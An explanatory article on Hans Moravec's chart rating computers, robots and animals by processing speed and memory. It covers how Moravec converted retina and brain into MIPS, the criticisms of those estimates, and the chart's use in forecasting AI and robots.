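# Moravec's chart comparing the computing power of machines and animals

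## What the chart shows and where it came from

Moravec's chart plots computers, robots and living things by processing speed and memory. The roboticist Hans Moravec published it in 1998, in a paper on when computers would match the human brain and in his book *Robot*. Moravec estimated that the robots of the 1990s had about as much computing power as insects, and that the human brain had about a million times more.

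In the 1970s, Moravec worked at Stanford University on the Cart, a wheeled robot that a mainframe computer steered using a television camera. He later built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) recalled that the Cart took about five hours to cross a large room, and he attributed its slowness to computers far too weak to match animal vision.

### The axes and the points

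The vertical axis shows speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a single step of a program. In *Robots, After All*, Moravec (2003) gives the example of adding two ten-digit numbers. The horizontal axis shows memory in megabytes. A megabyte is a million bytes, and one byte holds about one letter of text.

Both scales are logarithmic. Each division up the chart represents a thousandfold increase in speed, and each division to the right represents a thousandfold increase in memory, so an entity two divisions above another computes a million times as fast. A linear scale could not show such a wide range legibly. If it placed the human brain a metre above the baseline, a 1990s robot would be a thousandth of a millimetre above the baseline.

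Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, puts the human brain at 100 million MIPS and 100 million megabytes of memory. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is at 3 million MIPS. Its memory is small for that speed, at about 1,000 megabytes according to Wadhawan (2013) in *88 evolution of computer power per unit*. A spider and a nematode, a tiny roundworm, are much lower down. Samuel Albanie, who works on computer vision, notes that the spider is far above the worm in an essay partly reprinted in *The compute theory of everything* (2026).

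The comparison of robots with insects comes from the sentence that introduces the figure, where Moravec likens the mental power of Navlab, a self-driving vehicle from Carnegie Mellon with about 100 MIPS of computing, to that of a housefly with 100,000 neurons. The human figure of 100 million MIPS is a million times higher, or two divisions on the chart. Moravec uses "insect" broadly, for machines from 1 to about 1,000 MIPS, which is a whole division. In the same paper he calls 1 MIPS "barely insect power". In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) writes that robots with 10 MIPS have the brainpower of middling insects, and by 2003 he was matching insects with personal computers of about 1,000 MIPS.

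Memory has its own axis because a fast machine with little memory can run only small programs. In most computers, memory and speed have risen together. The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations a second. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had a million of each, a supercomputer of 1990 a billion, and the largest machines of the late 1990s a trillion. Dividing memory by speed gives roughly the time a computer takes to run once through its own memory, which is about a second for all these machines. In the chart's units, that is one megabyte per MIPS. Because the scales are logarithmic, machines with the same ratio lie on a straight diagonal line.

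Moravec illustrates the ratio of memory to speed with the Apple Macintosh, which stayed at half a MIPS through several models. The 1984 model with an eighth of a megabyte seemed very fast but could hold only small programs. The model with half a megabyte ran larger programs at a tolerable speed. The last half-MIPS model had four megabytes, took eight seconds to go through them, and was intolerably slow.

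Devices that work at a different pace from people fall to one side of the diagonal. Fast devices, such as video processors and the controllers of high-performance aircraft, have many MIPS for each megabyte, while slow ones, such as time-lapse security cameras, have many megabytes for each MIPS. Moravec suspected that flying insects, which seem to be a few times faster than humans, also have more MIPS for each megabyte. Deep Blue's ratio was much higher, and on Wadhawan's figures it could have gone through its memory in a three-thousandth of a second.

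### What a rating means

Because nobody can directly measure an animal's speed in MIPS, Moravec's chart rates each entity by the speed and memory of "the smallest universal computer needed to mimic their behavior". This wording comes from the caption on page 58 of *Robot*, which Moravec (1998) reproduces in *MIPS and megabytes*. A universal computer is a general-purpose machine that, with the right program, can do what any other machine of its size does.

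The definition concerns behaviour, so it does not require neurons to execute anything like instructions. It also specifies the *smallest* sufficient machine, which assumes a very efficient program, and in 1998 no program did everything a spider does. Moravec estimated the animal ratings indirectly, from the size of each animal's nervous system and the computing power needed to do the work of a human retina.

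Deep Blue is easier to rate because its builders knew what it did. Its 256 special-purpose chips examined 200 million chess positions a second. A chess program on an ordinary computer uses about 16,000 instructions for each position. To keep up, an ordinary computer would need 200 million × 16,000, or 3.2 trillion, instructions a second, which Moravec rounds to 3 million MIPS. This rating holds only for chess. For any other task, Deep Blue had just its general-purpose processors, rated at about a thousand MIPS, which would put it more than a whole division lower on the chart.

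The chart marks universal computers with asterisks because, with suitable software, they could imitate any animal or other computer at the same location. An entity's location is defined by the computing capacity needed to imitate it. Specialised entities, including animals, cannot imitate the others at their location.

Moravec uses humans as his example. A 100-million-MIPS computer could run a program that thinks like a person. A person could not do that computer's work, because our capacity for general calculation is under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. The two figures for the same brain differ by a factor of more than 100 trillion, or over four and a half divisions of the chart. Moravec attributes the gap to what the brain evolved to do. Tens of billions of neurons that serve vision and movement can barely process one digit a second. If a surgeon could rewire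 the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would calculate a million times faster than a 1-MIPS machine.

Most of the other noncomputer entities on the chart have no general-purpose ability. Moravec estimates that a universal machine may use ten or more times the resources of one that does a single job, but it can change jobs with a new program, whereas a specialised machine has to be replaced. An animal's rating is the computing power a general-purpose machine would need to imitate it, so a purpose-built circuit might need only a tenth as much.

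### The forerunner of the 1970s

Moravec had drawn a chart of this kind two decades earlier, with different units. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, took two measures from information theory. If a system can pass from its present state to any of N equally likely next states, its "compute energy" is

CE = log₂ N bits,

and if the change takes t seconds, its "compute power" is

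CP = log₂ N / t bits per second.

Compute energy is calculated over all the states a system might ever reach and corresponds to memory, while compute power corresponds to speed. A completely predictable system has zero of both.

Moravec applied the measures to the KA-10, a model of the PDP-10 computer on which much AI research then ran. Each microsecond it could select from 2⁵ instructions, 2⁴ registers and 2¹⁸ memory locations, which gives 27 million bits per second. He lowered this to about 8.5 million because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. The machine's memory held 9.4 million bits. For a human he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and silent a thousand times a second. That makes 40 trillion bits per second, which he described as about a million times the power of the KA-10.

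The measurement section of the 1976 essay has these sums but no plot of them. *Intelligent Machines*, the revision of 3 September 1977, plots them, as does a later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978). The vertical axis is compute power and the horizontal axis is compute energy. A pocket calculator is lowest, at about a thousand bits per second, followed by a sponge and a slug. Next come the KA-10 and its successor, the KL-10, and above them the big scientific computers of the day, the CDC 7600, the IBM 360/195 and the Cray. A bee is about level with the Cray. Higher still are a wind-tunnel simulator that NASA had proposed but nobody had yet designed, human vision, a chimp and a human. A sperm whale, which has the largest brain of any animal, is at the top.

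The small animals' heights on the chart, which show their speeds, come from rough neuron counts. Moravec estimated a hundred neurons for most animals that stay in one place, a thousand for a slug and a million for a bee. At a thousand switchings per neuron per second, these counts give 10⁵, 10⁶ and 10⁹ bits per second, the speeds plotted for the sponge, the slug and the bee. Between the 1977 and 1978 versions, all three kept their speeds but moved left, to memories hundreds or thousands of times smaller, while the chimp and the human stayed where they were.

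Moravec's 1970s plot marks animals with asterisks and machines with plus signs, but his 1998 chart uses asterisks for universal computers. The earlier plot also measures a different quantity, the number of states a thing can itself reach, whereas the 1998 chart rates a thing by how big a computer could replace it.

### From *Mind Children* to *Robot*

Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power rose each time he revised it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) says he first wrote up an estimate in 1974, of about one trillion operations a second, or a million MIPS. For the book *Mind Children* (1988), he redid the calculation from the retina and reached 10 trillion. For *Robot*, he changed how he scaled up from retina to brain and reached 100 trillion, the 100 million MIPS shown on the chart. These changes of method raised the estimate by a factor of 100 in about 25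 years, or two-thirds of a division on the chart, which suggests that no animal's position is firmly fixed.

The journal received the paper with the chart, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, in December 1997. Carnegie Mellon's record places it in the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism* (now the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*), in March 1998. The paper lists the book as forthcoming from Oxford University Press, with the working title *Robot, Being*. Moravec also put a preview of the relevant chapter on his website. In that preview, *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) uses "general-purpose" computers in a draft of the caption, where the printed book uses "universal" ones to mean the same thing.

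Some later writers, such as Wadhawan, date *Robot* to 1999. Moravec's own pages for the book's figures give "Oxford, 1998", which is more reliable because it comes from the author.

### The graphs of computing over time

The paper and the book contain other graphs that people often mistake for this one. They also have MIPS on a logarithmic vertical axis, but the horizontal axis shows years, and memory does not appear. One of them, which Moravec (1998) titled *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, shows how many MIPS $1,000 would buy from 1900 onward, with data from 150 machines. An expensive machine is much lower on that graph than on the speed-and-memory chart. Moravec says the biggest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. A $20 million machine that ran at 2 million MIPS would be at 2 million on the speed-and-memory chart but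 at only 100 on the price graph.

A second graph, in *The big freeze*, Moravec (1998), leaves out price and shows the power of the computers that AI researchers used. Their power stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 and then doubled yearly. The exception was chess machines, which had access to much stronger hardware and are marked on the graph by a row of chess knights.

Animals appear along the edge of these graphs. In a version that runs to 2000, captioned *AI's Sudden Boil*, each organism on the right marks the least powerful general-purpose computer that could produce "similarly complex behavior". This is a looser standard than mimicking the animal, because a robot's behaviour could be as complex as a lizard's without resembling it. The version in *Robots, After All* has a column headed "Brain Equivalent" beside a timeline of when similar animals first appear in the fossil record. The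 graphs came to serve as forecasts because readers can follow the curve to the year when a given sum will buy the equivalent of a given animal's brain.

The price graph seems to be the one that usually circulates. Boing Boing reproduced it in 2009 as "Evolution of Computer Power/Cost", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used Moravec's list of computers for his own chart, according to the sources in *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*. Wadhawan mixes up the two kinds of chart, explaining the ratio of megabytes to MIPS and then illustrating it with an "evolution slide" of predictions for what $1,000 will buy. *How Smart Can an Apple IIe Be?* (Wiley, 2008) takes a figure of 10 to 100 MIPS for a spider from Moravec's "plots" without specifying which. This is harmless because either kind of chart can be used for speed, though only the speed-and-memory chart can be used for an animal's memory.

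## How Moravec converted brains into MIPS

Moravec worked out how much computing a robot needs to do the job of the human retina, then scaled that figure up by the size of the brain. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is an outlying part of the brain that scientists can study fairly easily, even in living animals. By the 1990s, robot vision programs could do some of its work.

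### From retina to brain

A human retina has about 100 million neurons. Its light-sensitive cells feed further layers of neurons, which feed a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. In Moravec's account, each ganglion cell covers one patch of the image and signals either an edge, where brightness changes across the patch, or motion, where brightness changes over time. The retina therefore makes a million detections for each image, and seems to process about ten images a second.

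Robot vision programs take about 100 instructions to make one such detection. To match the retina, a computer would need

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec gives the volume of the human brain as 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying his figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, the human rating on the chart.

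This multiplication works only if a piece of brain does about as much computing as a piece of retina of the same size. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec admits that most of the brain remains mysterious, but he supposes that its neurons do about as much work as those of the visual system. In his 2000 article, he calls this step "a risky extrapolation".

The ratio of 100,000 is also higher than his own measurements imply. The 1998 paper describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times larger. The 2000 article describes a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which makes the ratio about 37,500 if the patch is square and 48,000 if it is round. With these ratios, matching the human brain would take 30 to 50 million MIPS. The difference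 is barely visible on the chart because each division represents a thousandfold increase.

Other measurements of the retina change the rating more. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites Sarpeshkar's estimate that the human retina covers 2,500 square millimetres and has a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. With that volume, the brain is less than 4,000 times larger than the retina, and the human rating falls to under 4 million MIPS, barely above Deep Blue.

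### Memory

To estimate memory capacity, Moravec counted synapses, the connections between neurons, because the best evidence suggested that they store most of a nervous system's information. Molecular changes can put a synapse into distinguishable states, and he assumed each synapse had enough of them to hold one byte. A brain with 100 trillion synapses would then hold 100 trillion bytes, or 100 million megabytes.

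Because this equals the figure for speed, the human brain lies on the same diagonal as ordinary computers. Moravec took this match as evidence that the ratio holds for nervous systems too. The evidence is weak, since he chose one byte for convenience and either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. *Hostages* (2026) puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, so Moravec's count is at the low end. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a memory of about 10¹⁵ bytes, which would move the human point a third of a division to the right.

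### The rule applied to animals

If 100 million MIPS can do the work of 100 billion neurons, each neuron is worth a thousandth of a MIPS, or 1,000 instructions a second. A housefly with 100,000 neurons therefore gets 100 MIPS.

Moravec based his estimates for larger animals on brain weight. Dividing 100 million MIPS by the human brain's 1,500 grams gives about 67,000 MIPS per gram, and he put a gram of rat brain at 50,000. At the rat's rate, a goldfish's 0.1-gram brain gets 5,000 MIPS. Moravec wrote that personal computers in 1999 matched insect nervous systems but fell short of the goldfish brain and the human retina. He rated a mouse at 100,000 MIPS, which fits his remark elsewhere that a human brain is a thousand times the size of a mouse's. At the rat's rate, though, 100,000 MIPS would require two grams of brain tissue, several times what a mouse has.

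Moravec acknowledged that a thousand instructions a second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second. He meant the figure for very efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons without modelling each one. The rule is least reliable at the bottom of the chart, because a housefly has only about a hundred groups of that size and the nematode, with 302 neurons, has less than one.

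The housefly's rating also depends on a change of method. Moravec scaled from retina to brain by volume, but from brain to fly by number of neurons. The retina's 100 million neurons do the work of 1,000 MIPS, or 10 instructions a second each. If a fly's neurons did the same amount of work as retinal ones, the fly would get 1 MIPS instead of 100, which is two-thirds of a division lower on the chart. Moravec preferred volume for the human brain because its neurons tend to be much larger than the retina's. By the same reasoning, a fly's rating should depend on the size of its neurons as well as their number.

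### Why the human figure kept rising

Moravec reached his first figure, 10¹² operations a second, by estimating the number of switching operations in the brain and comparing it with switching in computer circuits, without using the retina. Many AI researchers at the time, including his adviser, John McCarthy, thought this was far too high. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the AI ideas of the day would guarantee human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough.

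Moravec started from the retina to get the figure of 10¹³ in *Mind Children*. He repeated the figure in *The Universal Robot* as the equivalent of ten thousand Cray supercomputers. He later recalled that he had scaled up by neuron count. But the counts in his 1998 paper, 100 billion neurons in the brain and 100 million in the retina, give a ratio of 1,000 and a total of 10¹², while a total of 10¹³ requires a ratio of 10,000.

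Moravec used 1,000 MIPS for the retina in both books. His estimate for the brain rose to 10¹⁴ instructions per second in 1998 entirely because he scaled by volume. Carlsmith compares the brain with the retina on several measures, and the table applies his ratios to Moravec's retina figure.

| Measure | Brain compared with retina | Resulting human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 to 10 million MIPS |
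| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 million MIPS |
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 to 100 million MIPS |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 100 million to 1 billion MIPS |

The highest rating is a thousand times the lowest, so the choice of measure alone can move the human point by a whole division.

### Deep Blue as a cross-check

Moravec concluded that Deep Blue's chess match against Kasparov supported his extrapolation from the retina. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS was only about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the human brain, yet it won by 3½ games to 2½. If the human figure is right, Kasparov was applying his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of about 1/30. Moravec found this plausible because chess is a strange problem for a human brain.

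Moravec offered no independent evidence that Kasparov's efficiency was 1/30. He got the fraction by dividing Deep Blue's MIPS rating by the estimate of human computing power he was checking. The same calculation gives an efficiency of about 1/3 with the *Mind Children* figure of 10 million MIPS, and 1/3,000 with a human figure of 10 billion MIPS. Neither result is obviously absurd, because people can be almost arbitrarily inefficient at tasks they did not evolve to do. Moravec's figures for human arithmetic imply an efficiency below one in 100 trillion.

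His earlier estimates did not predict the ratio either. According to *Natural Language Processing* (1996), Moravec had put grandmaster chess at 10,000 MIPS and the human brain at 10 million, a ratio of one to a thousand. Deep Blue had 300 times the computing power he had estimated for grandmaster chess. The comparison is inexact because a world champion is stronger than an ordinary grandmaster, but the gap shows that playing strength was only loosely tied to MIPS.

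The match is at most evidence against estimates that put the human brain below 3 million MIPS, since Kasparov could not have used more than his whole brain to play. Even that conclusion assumes that no program could play as well on less hardware. Deep Blue's MIPS rating reflects its reliance on search speed, and a program that was better at choosing which positions to examine could need far fewer instructions.

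### Sandberg's objections

The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg challenged the conversion in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), although he called the brain estimates "fairly robust" overall and accepted one byte per synapse.

Sandberg first objected to the unit. A computer's MIPS rating depends heavily on the processor's design and on the benchmark, the test program used to measure it, so the rating may be uninformative about very different systems. Moravec replied that he used several standard suites of benchmarks, which usually agreed to within a factor of two. His reply answers the objection only for computers, because brains cannot run a benchmark. Sandberg thought the problem was minor for estimates to the nearest power of ten.

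Sandberg was more concerned that the retina might be a poor sample of the brain. The retina is highly optimised, regular in structure and necessarily flat, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power. Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He thought his human figure could be too high, because vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue. But the figure could also be too low, because the rest of the brain, free of those constraints, may have evolved better solutions.

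Two retina researchers whom Carlsmith later interviewed were fairly open to the comparison. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister saw nothing particularly simple about the retina, which probably has a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. He was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to set an upper limit on how hard the brain is to simulate. He expected human-level AI to need less computing power than simulating the brain, because the brain uses huge numbers of noisy neurons to represent a single variable, which silicon does not have to do.

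Stephen Baccus was more cautious in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020). He answered "maybe" when asked whether neurons in the cortex take about as much computing to model as neurons in the retina, though he thought a comparison by volume might work. A neuron in the cortex can have tens of thousands of inputs. Signals in the retina mostly travel one way, while regions of the cortex constantly send signals back to one another, so a model of the cortex might have to track the timing of signals more precisely. Baccus still did not expect such a model to need the detailed biology of each cell.

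Sandberg also wanted to scale by neurons instead of volume, because the retina and the brain have different structures. He put the brain at 10¹¹ to 10¹² neurons, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina's 10⁸, and concluded that Moravec's human figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. But multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by those ratios gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure ten to a hundred times too large.

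Moravec did not point out the slip. He defended using volume by arguing that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same energy and material, and so should maximise computing per unit of volume. He suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. This is a reasonable case against just counting neurons, but it does not establish that evolution reached the same computing density in both tissues.

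Sandberg got a higher figure by counting nerve impulses. He divided the roughly 30 billion neurons of the cortex into columns of about 100, each acting as a unit, and rounded the result to 10⁸ columns. If each column connects to about 1% of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. At 100 impulses per second on each link, and one instruction per impulse, the brain needs 10¹⁶ instructions per second. That is 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec, whose own estimate in the 1970s had counted switching events, replied that counting them is not very useful, because the same number of events can produce very different amounts of useful computation.

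Another commentator, Paul Hughes, argued that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, might also process information, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had compared the output of the whole retina with the output of a program, so his figure already covered every mechanism inside the cells, unless the retina produced results that nobody yet suspected.

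### Newer models of the retina

Moravec's calculation leaves out several functions of the retina that Carlsmith lists: anticipating motion, signaling when an expected stimulus fails to appear, adapting to changes in light and suppressing vision during rapid eye movements. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought Moravec's figures for the robot vision tasks were probably accurate. How much computation the other functions add is an open question.

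Recent models suggest that they could add a great deal. Baccus and his colleagues trained a neural network to predict how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. It needs about 20 billion floating-point operations to predict one second of one cell's output. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Researchers now usually measure AI hardware in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. These operations are only roughly comparable with instructions, but if we count each as one instruction, Moravec's human figure is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

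The network shares most of its computation between cells, so predicting 2,500 cells together takes only 22.4 billion FLOP/s, or about 10 million per cell. Moravec had assumed 1,000 instructions a second per cell. Extending the network to a million ganglion cells gives 10¹³ FLOP/s for the retina, and a similar calculation from another group's network gives 10¹⁴. Scaling these up with Carlsmith's ratios gives between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

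He treated these totals as only weak evidence that the brain needs that much computing power. He was unsure how the networks would scale to a full retina, and nobody had shown that they had to be so large. The networks also predict the exact firing of cells, which may take far more computing than extracting the same information from an image. Some networks that recognise objects in larger colour pictures run on about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and they probably do some of the retina's work too.

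### Counting signals instead

Other estimates count the brain's signals instead of starting from the retina. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the upper limit for the brain at about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The paper also misquotes Moravec's human figure as 100 MIPS, which was his rating for a housefly. Bostrom's figure allows for simulating every neuron individually, at a million operations a second each. He accepted that Moravec's figure of a thousand per neuron might be enough if engineers could replace groups of neurons with simpler modules. But those modules would come too late to help if engineers first had to build a whole brain to learn how to design them.

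Carlsmith's main estimate starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second across the brain. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which he thought would also cover learning and determining whether each neuron fires. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

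Moravec's 10¹⁴ falls inside this range, but the range covers one and a third divisions of the chart. The range also measures something slightly different. Moravec rated an animal by the *smallest* computer that could imitate it. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares his task to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks would be enough for a new one. The old bridge can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how few a better design would need.

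Estimates from 2025 and 2026 have not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the figure Carlsmith thought was probably enough. It notes that published figures range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ because the question has "no canonical answer".

Much larger figures come from work on brain emulation, which aims to copy a brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008. The top of that range assumes far more biological detail than Moravec's rating requires, so it is not evidence against his figure.

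Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate that the human brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and has 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes of memory, both tens of thousands of times Moravec's values. They simulated small groups of neurons, often only five or ten, and proposed that the brain stores information in the groups' long repeating patterns of activity. To support their estimate, they calculate that a brain this powerful would be up to 79% efficient under Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. This shows that their figure is physically possible, but not that the brain computes near the limit.

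## How the chart was used to track and forecast AI

Moravec's ratings compare machines with animals but contain no dates. To turn the comparison into a forecast, he added the premise that AI improves as fast as AI researchers get faster computers. In the preview of his 1998 book, he writes that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". If he was right, robots should match each animal soon after computers with that animal's computing power became affordable.

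### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec estimated that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, yet AI made disappointing progress in those decades. He argued that AI researchers did not get this extra power, because their funding fell about as fast as the price of computing and they kept buying cheaper machines of the same speed. AI laboratories used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade, all running at roughly 1 MIPS. By 1990 that speed cost only $1,000, and researchers began to buy faster machines. A typical AI program had 30 MIPS available by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

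Results improved at the same time. In the late 1980s, at about 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text using rules that programmers wrote for the parts of each letter. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 the program EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years. The same run would have taken almost five years on a 1-MIPS machine.

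Moravec's best evidence is chess, because chess programmers had fast hardware all along, lent by computer companies that wanted the publicity. The programs improved steadily, from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. But chess is unusually well suited to fast hardware, since a program that looks further ahead plays better. The chess record is therefore good evidence that speed helps once researchers have a method that can use it, but weaker evidence that speed determines the rate of progress where they have no such method.

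### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson pressed this point in the commentary published with Moravec's paper. He also asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the fastest computer available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that nobody had more than 1 MIPS. Hanson thought that some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

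In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical fitting a robot mapping program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors took so long to pass data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. He accepted that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would increase each remaining site's computing power a hundredfold, equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress. But he thought the political reaction would cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that the remaining sites would still be better off, and asked whether Moravec endorsed the plan.

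Moravec used a simple model that assumed a total budget of $200 million a year. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a computer with its support. The computer starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Full human performance requires 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase, which takes about 20 doublings.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Full AI possible in |
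|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 computer's worth | year 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | year 19 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | year 17 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | year 14 |

Dismissing 99% of the researchers would bring the dates forward by only six years, because computer prices halve every year and the gain from that soon exceeds any gain from spending a fixed budget differently. Moravec assumed the saved salaries would go unspent, but spending them on computers too would bring the dates forward by at most another year.

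Each date also assumes that the remaining researchers will have made all the necessary discoveries by the time the hardware is ready. Moravec doubted that ten people could, because engineering, like evolution, advances by trial and error, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the model left out this trial and error. It needed to include the number of trials AI requires, the cost of each, and how the number of trials depends on people and computers. If adding workers never made each one less productive, he noted, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

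Hanson's other objection was that many AI researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and he saw no reason why faster computers should help there. They had avoided fields where progress had followed computer speed, such as chess and speech recognition, because those fields seemed limited by speed. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he never directly said whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of knowledge.

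Later developments in AI support both men to some extent. Neural networks now acquire most of their knowledge by training on huge collections of text and images, which takes vast amounts of computing. But researchers first had to invent networks that could learn this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, makes a more general argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and others. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires given that knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the available computing.

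### Robots as milestones

Moravec also used animals to track the progress of robots. In his account, the light-seeking "tortoises" that William Grey Walter built around 1950 behaved like bacteria. He likened the Hopkins Beast, which wandered corridors in the early 1960s looking for wall outlets to recharge from, to a single-celled paramecium. Neither robot had a computer, so Moravec matched them to organisms by behaviour alone.

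From 1970 Moravec could also compare robots with animals by computing power. He called the slow-moving Stanford Cart, which had 1 MIPS in 1980, "sluglike". In the early 1990s, robots with 10 MIPS mapped corridors and matched the tiniest fish or a middling insect. By 2000 his programs, which he called guppylike, used 1,000 MIPS and could build detailed three-dimensional maps of a room.

Moravec then continued the sequence into the future with four generations of "universal robots", general-purpose machines that would do physical chores the way personal computers do office work. A lizardlike robot could run programs for almost any simple chore but could not adapt to the unexpected. A mouselike robot would learn from rewards and punishments. A monkeylike robot would rehearse tasks in a mental simulation before trying them, and a humanlike one would also reason abstractly. The table lists the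 dates and computing power given for each generation in *The Universal Robot* (1991), *Rise of the Robots* (1999) and the 2003 article.

| Generation | 1991 forecast | 1999 forecast | 2003 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizardlike | 2000–2010; 1,000 MIPS | 2010; 5,000 MIPS | 2020; 10,000 MIPS |
| Mouselike | 2010–2020 | no date; 100,000 MIPS | about 2033; 300,000 MIPS |
| Monkeylike | 2020–2030 | no date; 5 million MIPS | about 2043; 10 million MIPS |
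| Humanlike | 2030–2040 | 2040; 100 million MIPS | about 2053; 300 million MIPS |

Between 1991 and 2003, the forecast end dates for the last three generations of robots moved 13 years later, so the forecasts put these robots no closer than before. The computing requirements also rose.

Moravec also used evolution to estimate the date. Animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains as capable as a guppy's about 200 million years later. Robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. If evolutionary time roughly indicates engineering difficulty, robots should need about 35 years to match the remaining 350 million years of evolution, which gives 2038 when counted from 2003. The same article allows up to 50 years for humanlike robots, so Moravec did not treat the evolutionary estimate as precise.

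The lizardlike robots did not arrive in 2010. Moravec's company, Seegrid, had sold its first dozen robots by late 2007. They pulled loads around warehouses along routes that a person had shown them once. They used about 5,000 MIPS, the full lizard rating of 1999, but did only one kind of job, whereas the predicted robots were meant to do almost any chore. In *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), an update of the 1999 article, Moravec raised the lizard's rating to 20,000 MIPS but kept the 2010 date, although he had already moved it to 2020 elsewhere. He also raised the guppy's rating from 1,000 to 10,000 MIPS and gave its brain weight as 0.1 grams, up from 0.01 grams in the 2003 article. Ratings that change this easily are poor milestones, because raising an animal's rating can always explain why a robot falls short of it.

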